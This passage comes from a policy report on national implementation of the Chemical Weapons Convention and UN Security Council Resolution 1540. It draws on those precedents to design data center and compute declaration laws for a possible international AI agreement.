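| Laws covering all initial measures | 107 (57%) | 128 (66%) | 130 (67%) |
| Laws covering some of them | 35 (19%) | 36 (19%) | 36 (19%) |
| No law on record | 47 (25%) | 29 (15%) | 27 (14%) |
| At least one additional measure | 93 | 125 | 126 |
| Had sent the OPCW the text of some or all measures | 130 | 157 | 159 |

The three groups total 189 states in 2013 and 193 in the later years. The July 2025 overview appears to be the latest available.

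The number of complete laws rose by 23 in twelve years, or about two a year. If that pace continued, the 63 states that still lacked at least one initial measure in 2025 would need more than thirty years to catch up. The number of states with no law on record fell by 20, but the number with partial laws stayed almost the same. One likely reason is that some states passed incomplete laws while others completed theirs.

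These are largely the states' own accounts. Each spring the Secretariat sends every member a diplomatic note with forms, and it classifies each country using its answers, its earlier submissions and any legal texts the Secretariat has. It asks questions when the answers conflict. In 2025, some states described weaker laws than they had reported before, and a few corrected their answers after the Secretariat contacted them. The OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping in national administrations. At least seven of the 166 states that reported having a law had never sent the OPCW any of its text.

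If a state does not reply, the Secretariat generally leaves its entry unchanged. Kiribati and Niue last updated theirs in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012. All four count as covering every initial measure, although the members agreed on that list only in 2013. The Secretariat may itself have checked the laws against the new list, but those governments have not recently told it whether the laws are still in force.

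Better reporting may also account for part of the apparent progress. Only 53 states answered the Secretariat's request in 2014, compared with 140 in 2024 and 136 in 2025, and a country can move up a group by telling the OPCW about a law it already had. In 2025 the Secretariat added two states to the top group, the Philippines and Samoa, after considering their latest submissions and reviewing the information it had on their laws, so neither had necessarily just passed a new law. The 27 states with no law on record may include some that have one but never reported it.

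The counts also cover only what is in law, so a country can have all seven initial measures without ever having prosecuted anyone or checked a customs form.

### Regional differences

All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have laws covering every initial measure, as do 26 of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States and Australia. The share is lower elsewhere, at 38 of 56 in Asia, 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 25 of 52 in Africa. Of the 27 states with no law on record, 16 are in Africa, seven in Asia, and four in Latin America and the Caribbean.

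Income and administrative capacity probably explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. The three Western states that lag behind are Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, which are small but not poor. The OPCW says it is difficult to get their governments to treat the law as a priority. Burkina Faso, Burundi and Madagascar have far fewer resources, but each has all of the initial measures in place.

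Late membership also explains little about which countries lack a law. Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea have been members since the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997, but none had a law on record in 2025. Iraq joined in 2009 and has a complete law.

### Why drafts stall

By July 2025, 25 of the 27 states with no law had reported a draft; the exceptions were Eritrea and Papua New Guinea. Some of these drafts may be far from adoption, because the OPCW counts a draft as "under development and consideration" whether it is before parliament or shelved. Some governments told the Secretariat that their bills would soon go to the legislature. Others said theirs had been stuck for years, or that they needed help to write a new one. The entry for Equatorial Guinea's draft dates from 2007, Haiti's from 2016 and Benin's from 2017. Only nine of the 27 states answered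 the Secretariat's request in 2025.

In 2005 the OPCW reported that many governments had to build support at home and train the people involved before drafting could start. Some had nobody with the experience to write the bill, or needed those people for other work. Wars and economic trouble delayed others. Once a draft existed, an election or a change of government could send it back to the beginning, and in parliament it had to compete with other bills for time. The reasons the OPCW gave in 2025, described earlier, are much the same, except that a lack of drafting skill now seems to be a smaller problem, perhaps because the OPCW has spent two decades helping with drafting.

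Most of these obstacles would affect any bill, but a CWC bill is more vulnerable to them because hardly anyone at home is asking for it. If a country has no declarable plants, its companies gain little from the law and its voters have probably never heard of it, so a minister can postpone the bill for another year without political consequences. Only the National Authority has a standing reason to press for the bill, and that office can be very small.

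### How much the plan achieved

In its 2005 progress report, the OPCW credited the plan with speeding up national work and said the target date had helped. The number of completed laws does little to support this. The total rose by eight between October 2003 and October 2005, from 51 to 59, but had risen by twelve in the year before the plan. Part of that earlier rise may reflect governments reporting laws they already had, since the OPCW's published count of complete laws begins only in 2002.

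The percentages make the plan look slightly less successful than it was, because twenty states joined between October 2003 and October 2005, and probably few of them had a complete law when they joined. But even if none of the 59 laws belonged to a new member, the share of the original 154 members with a complete law would have risen only from 33 to 38 per cent.

The figures for drafting are more favorable. The number of drafts that the Secretariat had proposed or commented on rose from 36 to 152. Some of the 152 drafts were successive versions of the same bill, but together they came from 92 states. The OPCW estimates that the number of states making progress with legislation rose from about 100 to about 150 over the same period. In all, 107 states asked for some kind of help under the plan.

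The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. Of the 65 assistance visits the Secretariat made under the plan, 41 took place in 2005, and more than half of the 152 drafts date from the eleven months before the final count. Seven of the eight additional laws also appeared in that last year. Governments seem to have left the work until late. The rise also reflects the Conference's instruction to the Secretariat to offer more help.

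Two years was a short time for the whole process. Chile's bill spent almost that long in parliament alone and became law nearly fifteen years after the 2005 deadline. Most of the drafts the Secretariat had commented on were still awaiting parliamentary approval in October 2005, so some of the plan's effect must have come later. The 107 complete laws in 2013 are consistent with this, even allowing for the change of criteria.

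By then, governments were also under pressure from other sources. In April 2004, six months after the plan, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which required every UN member to have laws on chemical weapons, among others. A single statute could do much to satisfy both the plan and the resolution. The preamble to the Conference's 2005 decision mentioned UN resolutions calling on states to carry out their disarmament treaties, though it did not name any. Counterterrorism policy had been a source of pressure even before the plan. The OPCW's Council had adopted a decision in 2001 on the organization's contribution to fighting terrorism, and the Secretariat was already promoting national laws on that basis.

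The plan and the resolution both applied to every party, so no group of states faced only one of them. Biological weapons laws would offer a rough comparison, because Resolution 1540 required them too, but the BWC had no organization to press its members to pass them. If chemical weapons laws had spread much faster than biological weapons laws after 2004, the OPCW's efforts would be a plausible reason, although the chemical treaty's detailed requirements would also have played a part.

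The drafts are the result most safely credited to the plan. The Secretariat worked on them directly at the request of governments responding to the OPCW's deadline, though some of those governments may also have had Resolution 1540 in mind. It is uncertain how much the plan contributed to the laws that followed. Progress has been slower since 2013, but the remaining states are those that did not act despite earlier deadlines, visits and reminders, so the slowdown does not show that dropping the pressure of 2003–2005 was a mistake.

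The CWC made the task harder by letting states join first and legislate afterwards. Once a state has joined, the OPCW has little to withhold from it short of sanctions. The parties to an AI agreement could instead admit a host state only once its implementing law was in force. The agreement would then probably start later and with fewer members, but its inspectorate would not have to spend its first decades asking members to pass laws.

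## Legislative assistance under Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires states to legislate, and it binds them without signature or ratification. It binds Egypt, Israel and North Korea, for example, although none of them is a party to the CWC. The Council employs no legislative drafters, so a state that needs help with its law has to get it from another government or organization.

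### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council can make binding decisions about threats to peace. Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting any non-state actor that is trying to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery, such as missiles. Paragraph 2 requires each state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and anyone who assists or finances these acts.

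Paragraph 3 deals with the ingredients and equipment. Each state must have:

- measures to account for and secure these items in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection for them;
- border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-exports, on the related financing and transport, and on end users, with criminal or civil penalties for violations of the export control laws.

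These duties cover much that a chemical weapons law leaves out. Suppose a trading company arranges for a foreign factory to sell equipment for growing dangerous bacteria to a buyer in a third country. The goods never enter the company's country, so its customs officers never see them. The CWC does not regulate this deal, but paragraph 3 of the resolution requires controls on illicit brokering. A state that had enacted the OPCW's 2014 kit word for word would still need a rule on brokering, along with rules on nuclear material and missiles.

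In other ways the resolution is less demanding than the CWC. Companies do not have to report their production to an international body or admit international inspectors, so a government can carry out the whole resolution without giving foreign officials any power over private property.

Only part of Resolution 1540 is binding. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization, reads the first three paragraphs as enforceable duties and the rest as political commitments. For instance, the Council "calls upon" states to draw up lists of controlled goods rather than requiring them to. Even under the binding paragraphs, each government judges which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", because the Council defined neither word.

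Paragraph 7 recognizes that some states may lack the legal framework, experience or money to comply, and "invites" others to help them in response to specific requests. This help is voluntary, even though the resolution requires states to legislate.

### From national report to request

The resolution set up the 1540 Committee, which consists of all the Council's members, and called on states to report to it within six months, by 28 October 2004 according to the Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. In the *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama said that 185 UN members had sent a first report and eight had not. Including later updates, the Committee had received 539 reports. Some countries' information is old. Liberia last reported in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament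 Affairs (UNODA).

The Committee's Group of Experts records each country's laws in a matrix, a table that sets the resolution's duties against the three kinds of weapon. An empty cell may mean that a law is missing, or only that the government never reported the law it has. The Committee does not use the matrix to judge whether a state is complying. A new round of updates began in time for a 2027 review of the whole system, and states had until the end of May 2026 to send new information.

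A government can next write a voluntary action plan setting out its priorities, as 39 states had done by August 2025. If it wants outside help, it fills in a template from the Committee's website. According to UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, the state specifies the help it wants, the purpose, the relevant paragraph of the resolution and any related help it has already received. It can send the form with a diplomatic note through its mission in New York, or include the request in its national report or action plan.

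The Committee directly helps states with paperwork, such as writing the national report, the action plan or the request for assistance. A state that needs a new law, a review of existing laws, training or detection equipment asks for matchmaking, in which the Committee looks for a government or organization whose offer fits the request. The Committee works as a clearing house and does not draft statutes.

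The 1540 Committee has recently started to offer more guidance on content. Under a pilot project still under way in August 2025, it agreed to give governments examples of laws from different regions and legal systems. That would give a drafter something like the OPCW's compendium of national laws. In September 2025, the Committee adopted its first voluntary technical reference guide, which covers export controls, according to its *What's New?* page.

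### Who helps with the drafting

Most of the specialists work on one kind of weapon. The OPCW comments on chemical weapons laws. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises any member that asks, whatever the size of its nuclear program, on nuclear law, including safety, security and liability. VERTIC's *Legislative assistance to implement UN Security Council 1540* lists both, along with the small UN unit that supports the BWC. That unit passes on requests and offers of help, much as the 1540 Committee does, so a state that needs a biological weapons law can go through both before it finds a drafter.

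VERTIC covers all three fields. Its survey templates, the *Legislative Analysis Tools*, list 137 separate measures for the BWC and 163 for the CWC. A small justice ministry might find 300 measures discouraging, but VERTIC's staff will do the analysis if a government asks.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) helps with criminal laws under the international treaties on terrorism. Some governments offer help directly. Quinn, a British diplomat, told the Council that her country would share its legal and regulatory expertise (*The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all States to fully implement*). The European Union pays for a separate program on export controls.

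UNODA mostly works on the stages before and after drafting. Its *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes support for action plans, reviews by other governments and training for officials, partly through regional coordinators in Africa and Asia. In February 2026, for example, India and UNODA held a four-day course for more than 20 officials from nine countries. The work depends on voluntary contributions, and donors to its trust fund have included Andorra, one of the states whose chemical weapons laws remain incomplete.

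Regional bodies can bring neighboring governments together and follow a country's progress over several years. The Organization of American States does this in Latin America and the Caribbean through its counterterrorism committee, known by its Spanish initials, CICTE.

### Costa Rica

Several of these bodies have been working together in Costa Rica on the planning that comes before legislation. CICTE led a first workshop on a national action plan in August 2025. UNODA organized a second with CICTE and the 1540 Committee in San José on 29 and 30 April 2026, and Germany paid for it. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on turning the government's priorities into specific measures. DHL explained how it checks its supply chain.

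UNODA calls Costa Rica's experience a model for carrying out the resolution. That seems premature, because UNODA's June 2026 account mentions neither a finished plan nor a bill. If the plan identifies gaps in the law, the government can add a request for drafting help to the plan. The Committee would then have to find a provider, the provider and the ministries would have to agree on a text, and the legislature would have to pass it.

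Disputes between ministries are one reason bills stall. Costa Rica's workshop with nearly 20 institutions could still settle some of them before drafting starts, but whether it does will be clear only when there is a bill.

### Requests and results

Few governments use the matchmaking service. In June 2024, UNICRI counted 29 requests: 14 from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. A year later, the 1540 Committee had 33 requests on record, from 24 states. The committee took part in 32 outreach events in 2024 but received only four new requests that year and, as of August, none in 2025.

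More states need laws than have asked for a match. Of the 63 states without complete chemical weapons laws in July 2025, at least 39 were not among the 24 that had asked. Some have gone straight to the OPCW or VERTIC, which is quicker than going through the 1540 Committee in New York. Others may have no official with the time to write a request, or no minister who wants the law.

Critics say the matchmaking system leaves requests unmet, and some evidence supports them. When organizations working on the resolution in Latin America and the Caribbean met in Washington in February 2026, their tasks included reviewing the region's pending requests. A month later, several Council members mentioned poor access to technical assistance, particularly in developing countries. The supply of help is also uncertain. In 2024 the Committee asked every UN member and 39 organizations to update their offers,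 and by the following August two states and one organization had done so.

The number of unmet requests is harder to establish, because Alfaro did not tell the Council how many of the 33 had been matched with a provider or had led to a law. Requests for scanners and for criminal statutes count equally in that total, though a donor can deliver scanners without waiting for a parliament. The Committee would learn more about its own service if it published who responded to each request and what resulted.

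The Committee's latest comprehensive review, published in November 2022, covered developments since 2016. According to *Non-Proliferation* (2024), a briefing from the independent organization Security Council Report, the review found that states had strengthened their prohibitions on non-state actors, but that some still lacked money, technical expertise, legal frameworks or the capacity to apply the laws they had.

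Paragraph 3 requires every state to have export controls. UNODA reported in 2026 that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a major trading bloc, had enacted national export control legislation, and presented this as considerable progress over the past decade. The other five still had none, 22 years after the Council imposed the requirement.

### The Committee's own difficulties

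The Council created the Committee for no more than two years but has repeatedly extended its mandate. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2663 (2022)*, which passed unanimously, extends it until 30 November 2032. The resolution requires one comprehensive review after five years, due by December 2027, and another before the mandate comes up for renewal.

The Committee's members still have disputes despite its long mandate, and because it works by consensus, one government can hold up a decision. Its Group of Experts can have nine members but had only three in 2023 and six in March 2026. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) explains that the United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia insists that the Committee direct them strictly. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. In November 2025 the United States complained that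 one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, where they could help a government prepare an assistance request.

A British official who works on the subject told UNODA that in 2025 the Committee went through six revisions of its annual program of work without agreeing on one. In 2026 the United Kingdom, the Committee's vice-chair, wrote a draft that avoided the contentious subjects, and members adopted it with minor changes. But in mid-March the Council had still not appointed a Committee chair for the year, so the United States, which held the Council's monthly presidency, gave the annual briefing instead.

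These problems matter most for states that have no other contacts and depend on the Committee to find them an assistance provider. They do not stop a government from passing a law or contacting VERTIC directly.

### Can the Security Council make laws?

The Council's right to issue such a general order was controversial from the start. Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that most Chapter VII resolutions have dealt with specific situations. Even when the Council set up war crimes tribunals, it was responding to particular events in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Resolution 1540 and the 2001 resolution on terrorism, Resolution 1373, look like legislation because they regulate a form of behavior wherever it occurs.

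The objection is mainly about consent. States normally create general rules by treaty, and a government can decline to join a treaty it dislikes. Resolution 1540 bound every government, although only the Council's fifteen members could vote on it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Council's decisions override a state's other international obligations. The five permanent members can veto any rule they would not accept for themselves, and four of them (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) were among the resolution's seven sponsors (UN Security Council, 2004). India, which had no seat on the Council that year and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, sent a letter the day before the vote. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the resolution as "not easily adopted".

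The legal argument for Resolution 1540 is that states consented when they joined the UN, because Article 25 of the Charter commits them to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A critic can object that they agreed to let the Council deal with crises, not write permanent criminal law for everyone. But the Charter lets the Council determine what threatens the peace and does not limit it to threats from one country. The Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was such a threat, which is hard to dispute.

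There was also a practical case for this approach. A terrorist group could work from a country outside the relevant treaties, and a new treaty would have taken years to negotiate and would not have bound states that refused it. The Council made some allowance for national differences by having states adopt the laws under their own procedures, and paragraph 5 leaves rights and obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties unchanged.

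The Council seems to have acted within its powers, and most governments have behaved as if it did, with 185 sending reports. Their cooperation does not prove that they would accept the same method again. The Acronym Institute found that the final text met many of the early concerns but that some distrust remained, perhaps because of the Council's method. That distrust could affect the results, because a government that resents the order can satisfy it with a short report and a weak law, and is then hard to distinguish from one that simply lacks drafters.

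### A treaty duty or a Council mandate

The CWC and Resolution 1540 both leave the law to national parliaments, but they put different kinds of pressure on a government.

| | CWC | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | A treaty that the state chose to join | A Security Council decision that binds every state |
| Who drafts | The state, using the OPCW's sample texts and comments | The state, with help from any provider it or the Committee can find |
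| Deadline | The duty applies once the treaty takes effect for the state; the 2003 plan set a target of November 2005 | The duty has applied since April 2004, with no target date for laws; first reports were due that October |
| If the state does nothing | The OPCW names it in an annual report and offers help; the Conference can restrict its rights under Article XII | The Committee writes to it and meets its diplomats; the Council can take further decisions, which any permanent member can veto |

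An AI agreement could be a treaty or a Security Council resolution like 1540. A treaty would suit inspections better, because governments could negotiate in detail what inspectors may see in a data center and what companies must report. They could also create an inspectorate with staff to review draft laws. But a state could refuse to join a treaty and invite companies to build their data centers on its territory.

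A Council mandate would formally close that gap, since it would bind every possible host state at once. But the United States and China, which both have large AI industries, could each veto it. They would probably accept only duties they were willing to take on themselves. Resolution 1540 suggests these duties might be modest, because it gave no international body the right to inspect, even for nuclear weapons.

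Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers terrorists, but the main private actors in AI are companies operating legally, often with government permits and sometimes under government contracts. If the Council reused the definition in an AI resolution, a company could argue that its license put it outside the ban. The resolution would therefore have to name operators and tenants directly.

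A treaty and a Security Council resolution could also work together, as they do for chemical weapons. The treaty would provide for declarations and inspections among its members, and the resolution would require every other state to prohibit the most dangerous activities and control the trade in accelerators, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. The treaty would probably have to come first. In 2004 the Council was able to define the materials it wanted controlled by referring to existing treaties and arrangements that already listed chemicals and equipment. Without an AI treaty to refer to, its members would have to negotiate the technical definitions themselves, without the years of expert work that went into the Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

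## Compelling declarations from chemical plants and data centers

Whatever legal form an AI agreement took, its inspectorate would first need to know where the accelerators are and who is using them. Private companies hold most of this information. Chemical weapons laws, which have required factories to report for almost thirty years, show how a state can obtain it.

### The kit's declaration clauses

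In Chapter 3 of the OPCW's 2010 kit, who must declare depends on the chemical. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the wording covers anyone who has produced, processed or consumed them, anyone who has operated a facility where this happened, and anyone who expects to do so in future. If a pesticide company hires another firm's plant for a month to process such a chemical, both companies must declare the work. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the duty covers production, imports and exports. For unscheduled organic chemicals, only the plant's operator must declare, and the clause does not mention future production.

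Schedule 1 chemicals have stricter rules. Anyone who wants to acquire, keep, transfer, import, export or use one must first submit a declaration, which works much like a permit application. If the declared activity would put the state in breach of the treaty, for example by taking the state's total acquisitions for the year above one tonne, the authority must prohibit or limit the activity.

Companies also have to keep records. The kit leaves it to regulations to specify which records and for how long, as well as the forms, the supporting documents and the exact list of activities to declare. The authority "shall" make these regulations, which must enable it to send the OPCW complete declarations on time. The regulations may also exempt some cases. In 1997, the member states agreed that certain polymers do not count as discrete organic chemicals, the treaty's term for most carbon compounds.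 The OPCW suggests that a state exempt these polymers from declaration rather than change its legal definition.

Clause 3.2(2) lets the authority demand information by written notice from any person or company, because a drafter cannot foresee everyone who might hold it. The authority must have reason to believe that the recipient has information relevant to a national declaration, to carrying out the treaty or to enforcing the law. The recipient need not handle chemicals and could be a haulage firm, a bank or a former employee. The clause sets no time limit, provides no appeal and makes no exception for legal advice or self-incrimination, so a country whose general law does not cover these points should add provisions that do.

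In a footnote, the OPCW also suggests requiring chemical traders to tell the National Authority if they doubt that a buyer has a permitted purpose, for instance because the buyer is unlikely to need the full quantity for such a purpose.

### The British system

In the UK, companies first identify themselves, and the government then tells each of them what to report. Section 23 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (1996) lets the minister make regulations requiring people of a specified description to come forward. Section 22 lets the minister serve a notice on any person, demanding information that the minister has reasonable cause to believe the UK needs for the purposes of the treaty. The notice sets the form of the answer and a reasonable deadline, and it can cover events from before the act took effect. Another notice can require the recipient to keep records that would help in answering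 later demands. Ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence, as is knowingly giving a false answer.

*The Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996* (1996) put the first step into practice. The original version, since amended, required companies to identify themselves by 15 January if their activity in the previous year had passed a threshold. The thresholds ranged from 1 kilogram for the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemical to 200 tonnes for ordinary organic chemicals. Companies that expected to pass a Schedule 2 or 3 production threshold in the following year had to report this by 30 June, or give at least 45 days' notice if they made their plans later. At this stage a company had to give only its name, address and site addresses, and it had to report any change to these within 14 days.

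For ordinary organic chemicals, the 200-tonne threshold applied to the combined output of all the plants on a site under the same operational control, so a company could not avoid declaring by dividing its production among several buildings.

The UK's national declaration for the past year is due 90 days after the year ends, so the 15 January deadline left the government about ten weeks to collect and check the figures. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows that the system still runs on time. The UK sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days early, and its forecasts for 2026 in August and September. Companies file through a secure online database, and the National Authority, UKNA, deals with about 350 organizations a year.

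Most of these organizations handle small quantities. In 2025, 66 declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 activities, one declared Schedule 1 activities and none declared Schedule 3 production. In another category, 253 organizations reported amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals below the thresholds for individual declarations. The UK adds these amounts together and gives the OPCW only national totals.

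Many other states have comparable rules for ordinary chemical plants. According to the OPCW, by July 2025, 118 of the 193 parties had a full declaration regime for "other chemical production facilities", the plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, and 15 had a partial one, compared with 96 and 16 in 2013. The other 60 may not need such rules if they have no declarable plants, but a government that has never required companies to report their plants may not know whether it has any. A host state that believed it had no large data centers would face the same problem, so it too should require operators to identify themselves.

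### Who should declare for a data center

Proposals for governing AI are not yet developed enough for a parliament to copy their requirements into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. It adds that they depend on technology that is not yet good enough for governance, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a company trained. A law written now would therefore have to rely mostly on companies' own reports and records.

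Public information cannot replace these reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centers located sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips. A government could do better with its own records, but it would still need a law requiring reports to fill the gaps.

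The operator of a data center is the obvious party to declare the building. The operator is on the host state's territory, pays the electricity bill and knows which customers rent which halls, but it may know much less about what is inside the halls. At a colocation site, customers install their own servers in rented space, so the operator may not even have a list of the accelerators. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association, asked the European Commission to clarify which data such operators would be able to disclose under the EU's energy reporting rules. The association had an interest in lighter reporting, but operators do face this difficulty, and they would find details of a customer's training runs harder to obtain than its energy use.

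Tenants should therefore declare their own computing. The kit's Schedule 2 clause is a useful model because it covers both the person who carries out an activity and the person who operates the facility. An AI law could require declarations from anyone who operates a data center with accelerators above the threshold, anyone who controls what those accelerators compute, and anyone who expects to do either. The law should say "controls" rather than "rents" because some tenants resell capacity. A reseller would have to name any customer that took more than the threshold amount.

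The owner of the building or the chips may be a distant investor who knows little about daily operations. The owner should declare who controls it and report any sale or lease, but the law should not rely on the owner for technical details.

Importers can provide a count of chips that is independent of data centers' own declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using customs data to look for imports of accelerators that far exceed the needs of a region's declared data centers. This works well in a host state that makes no accelerators, because every chip has to cross the border. A state with its own chip factories would need declarations from those factories too.

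If a foreign tenant with no office in the host state refuses to declare, the state's best option is probably to put pressure on the operator, which it can fine or close. The law could forbid operators to supply capacity above the threshold to any tenant that has not registered with the National Authority and appointed a local representative. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a similar duty, which requires computing providers to verify their customers' identities. Honest operators would lose some business to competitors in countries without the rule, which is a reason to put it in the international agreement instead of leaving it to each host state.

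An AI version of clause 3.2(2) would cover people outside all these groups. The authority could ask an electricity company which customers draw a large, constant load, or a maintenance firm where it has installed cooling equipment for accelerators.

### What to declare, and when

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement with the most detailed list. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. A state could borrow the draft's reporting rules without sharing that aim. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register of its larger groups of accelerators, with their location, type, number, serial numbers where available,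 and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip.

Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a register of chip locations, so a host state will probably need one. Five include reports on how companies use their computing capacity. Scher and colleagues' draft goes furthest, requiring a report before each training run above a threshold, with all the code, access to all the data and an estimate of the computing needed. Many tenants would object to disclosing their code, so a law could begin by requiring the estimate, the dates and the purpose of the run, and let inspectors examine the code on site.

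The chemical timetable would be too slow for training runs. Annual figures are informative for a factory because it usually makes much the same products from year to year, but a large training run can start and finish between two annual declarations. An AI law could adapt the UK's 45-day rule for chemical production planned at short notice by requiring tenants to file a yearly forecast, then a separate notice before any large run missing from the forecast.

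The law should also require declarations about past training. Scher and colleagues want to limit further training of existing models, and they estimate that as of mid-2025, 50 to 100 of these models had used more computing than their draft would allow for a new one. To apply such a limit, the authority would have to know which models a tenant had already trained. Section 22 of the British act has suitable wording, since it also covers the period before the act took effect.

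### Power, chips or computing operations

A law needs thresholds, or every university laboratory would have to file a declaration. The proposals measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A threshold can apply to the total operations in one training run or to the operations a group of chips can perform each second. Scher and colleagues compare chips with the Nvidia H100, an accelerator that performs 989 trillion operations per second at a standard precision.

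Four of the eight proposals set numerical thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues and texts by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table gives the figures for training runs and computing speed as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The conversions into chips and power are approximate and use their estimate that 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt (kW) per H100.

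| Proposal | Monitoring or a license above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs of 10²² FLOP; groups of 16 H100s (16 kW) | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s, 0.1 MW) | Runs of 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s, 10 MW) |
| Aguirre | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s, 1 MW) | Runs of 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s, 100 MW) |

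The proposed thresholds for prohibiting training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, so a host state cannot treat any of them as settled. It should set the numbers in regulations, as the UK did with its tonnage thresholds.

Power is the easiest of the three measures to check, because the electricity company has its own record. But a data center full of ordinary web servers can use as much power as one that trains AI models, and newer accelerators may do more computing with the same power. A power threshold is therefore useful for finding buildings that might matter, but it cannot show which of them do.

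Counting chips is more precise, and inspectors can compare the count with what is in the racks. The law has to prevent operators from splitting a large group into small ones, much as the British rules do by adding up all the plants on a site. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on the same task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would therefore exceed their limit of 16.

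A threshold for training runs comes closest to what the proposals are meant to control, but only the tenant can readily calculate how much computation a run uses. A run may use data centers in several countries, so the tenant should have to declare the whole run, not just the part in the host state. The law also needs a rule for counting computation, because chips can work faster at lower numerical precision and a company could otherwise choose whichever method gave the smaller total. Scher and colleagues require the higher of two counts.

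Low thresholds depend heavily on honest reporting. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 1 MW data center has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container. Scher and colleagues accept that their limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce. They chose it partly because 16 chips would need about two years to perform the number of operations at which their draft prohibits a training run.

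A combination of reporting duties would work best. Data center operators would identify themselves once they reached either a power threshold or a chip threshold, and would then register their accelerators. Tenants would report their training runs.

### Laws that already require reports

The European Union already collects information from data centers, though for energy policy. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 applies to operators whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW. Their reports, due by 15 May each year, start with the data center's name, owner and operator, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act on the first phase* (2024). The other items include floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and data volumes, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved*.

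These rules would give a European host state a list of large sites and their power, but not which accelerators were inside or what tenants were training. The 500 kW threshold would also be too high for some proposals, since that much power could supply about 500 H100s, roughly thirty times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. On 21 September 2026, the Commission proposed a rating scheme based on the reports, but it would not help an AI inspectorate much. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the labels would grade energy and water efficiency, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU have two months to examine the proposal.

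Other laws require AI developers to report to the authorities. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of the point when training passes, or is certain to pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. These laws could apply to a data center tenant that trains large models, depending on where it does business, but not to an operator that only rents out machines. They also do not create a register of accelerators.

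The United States came closer to such a register in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or had computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The proposal carried out an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to collect information from industry but did not require it to collect these reports. A host state that has promised declarations to an inspectorate should require its authority to collect them, as the kit does with "shall".

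### An invented 100 MW site

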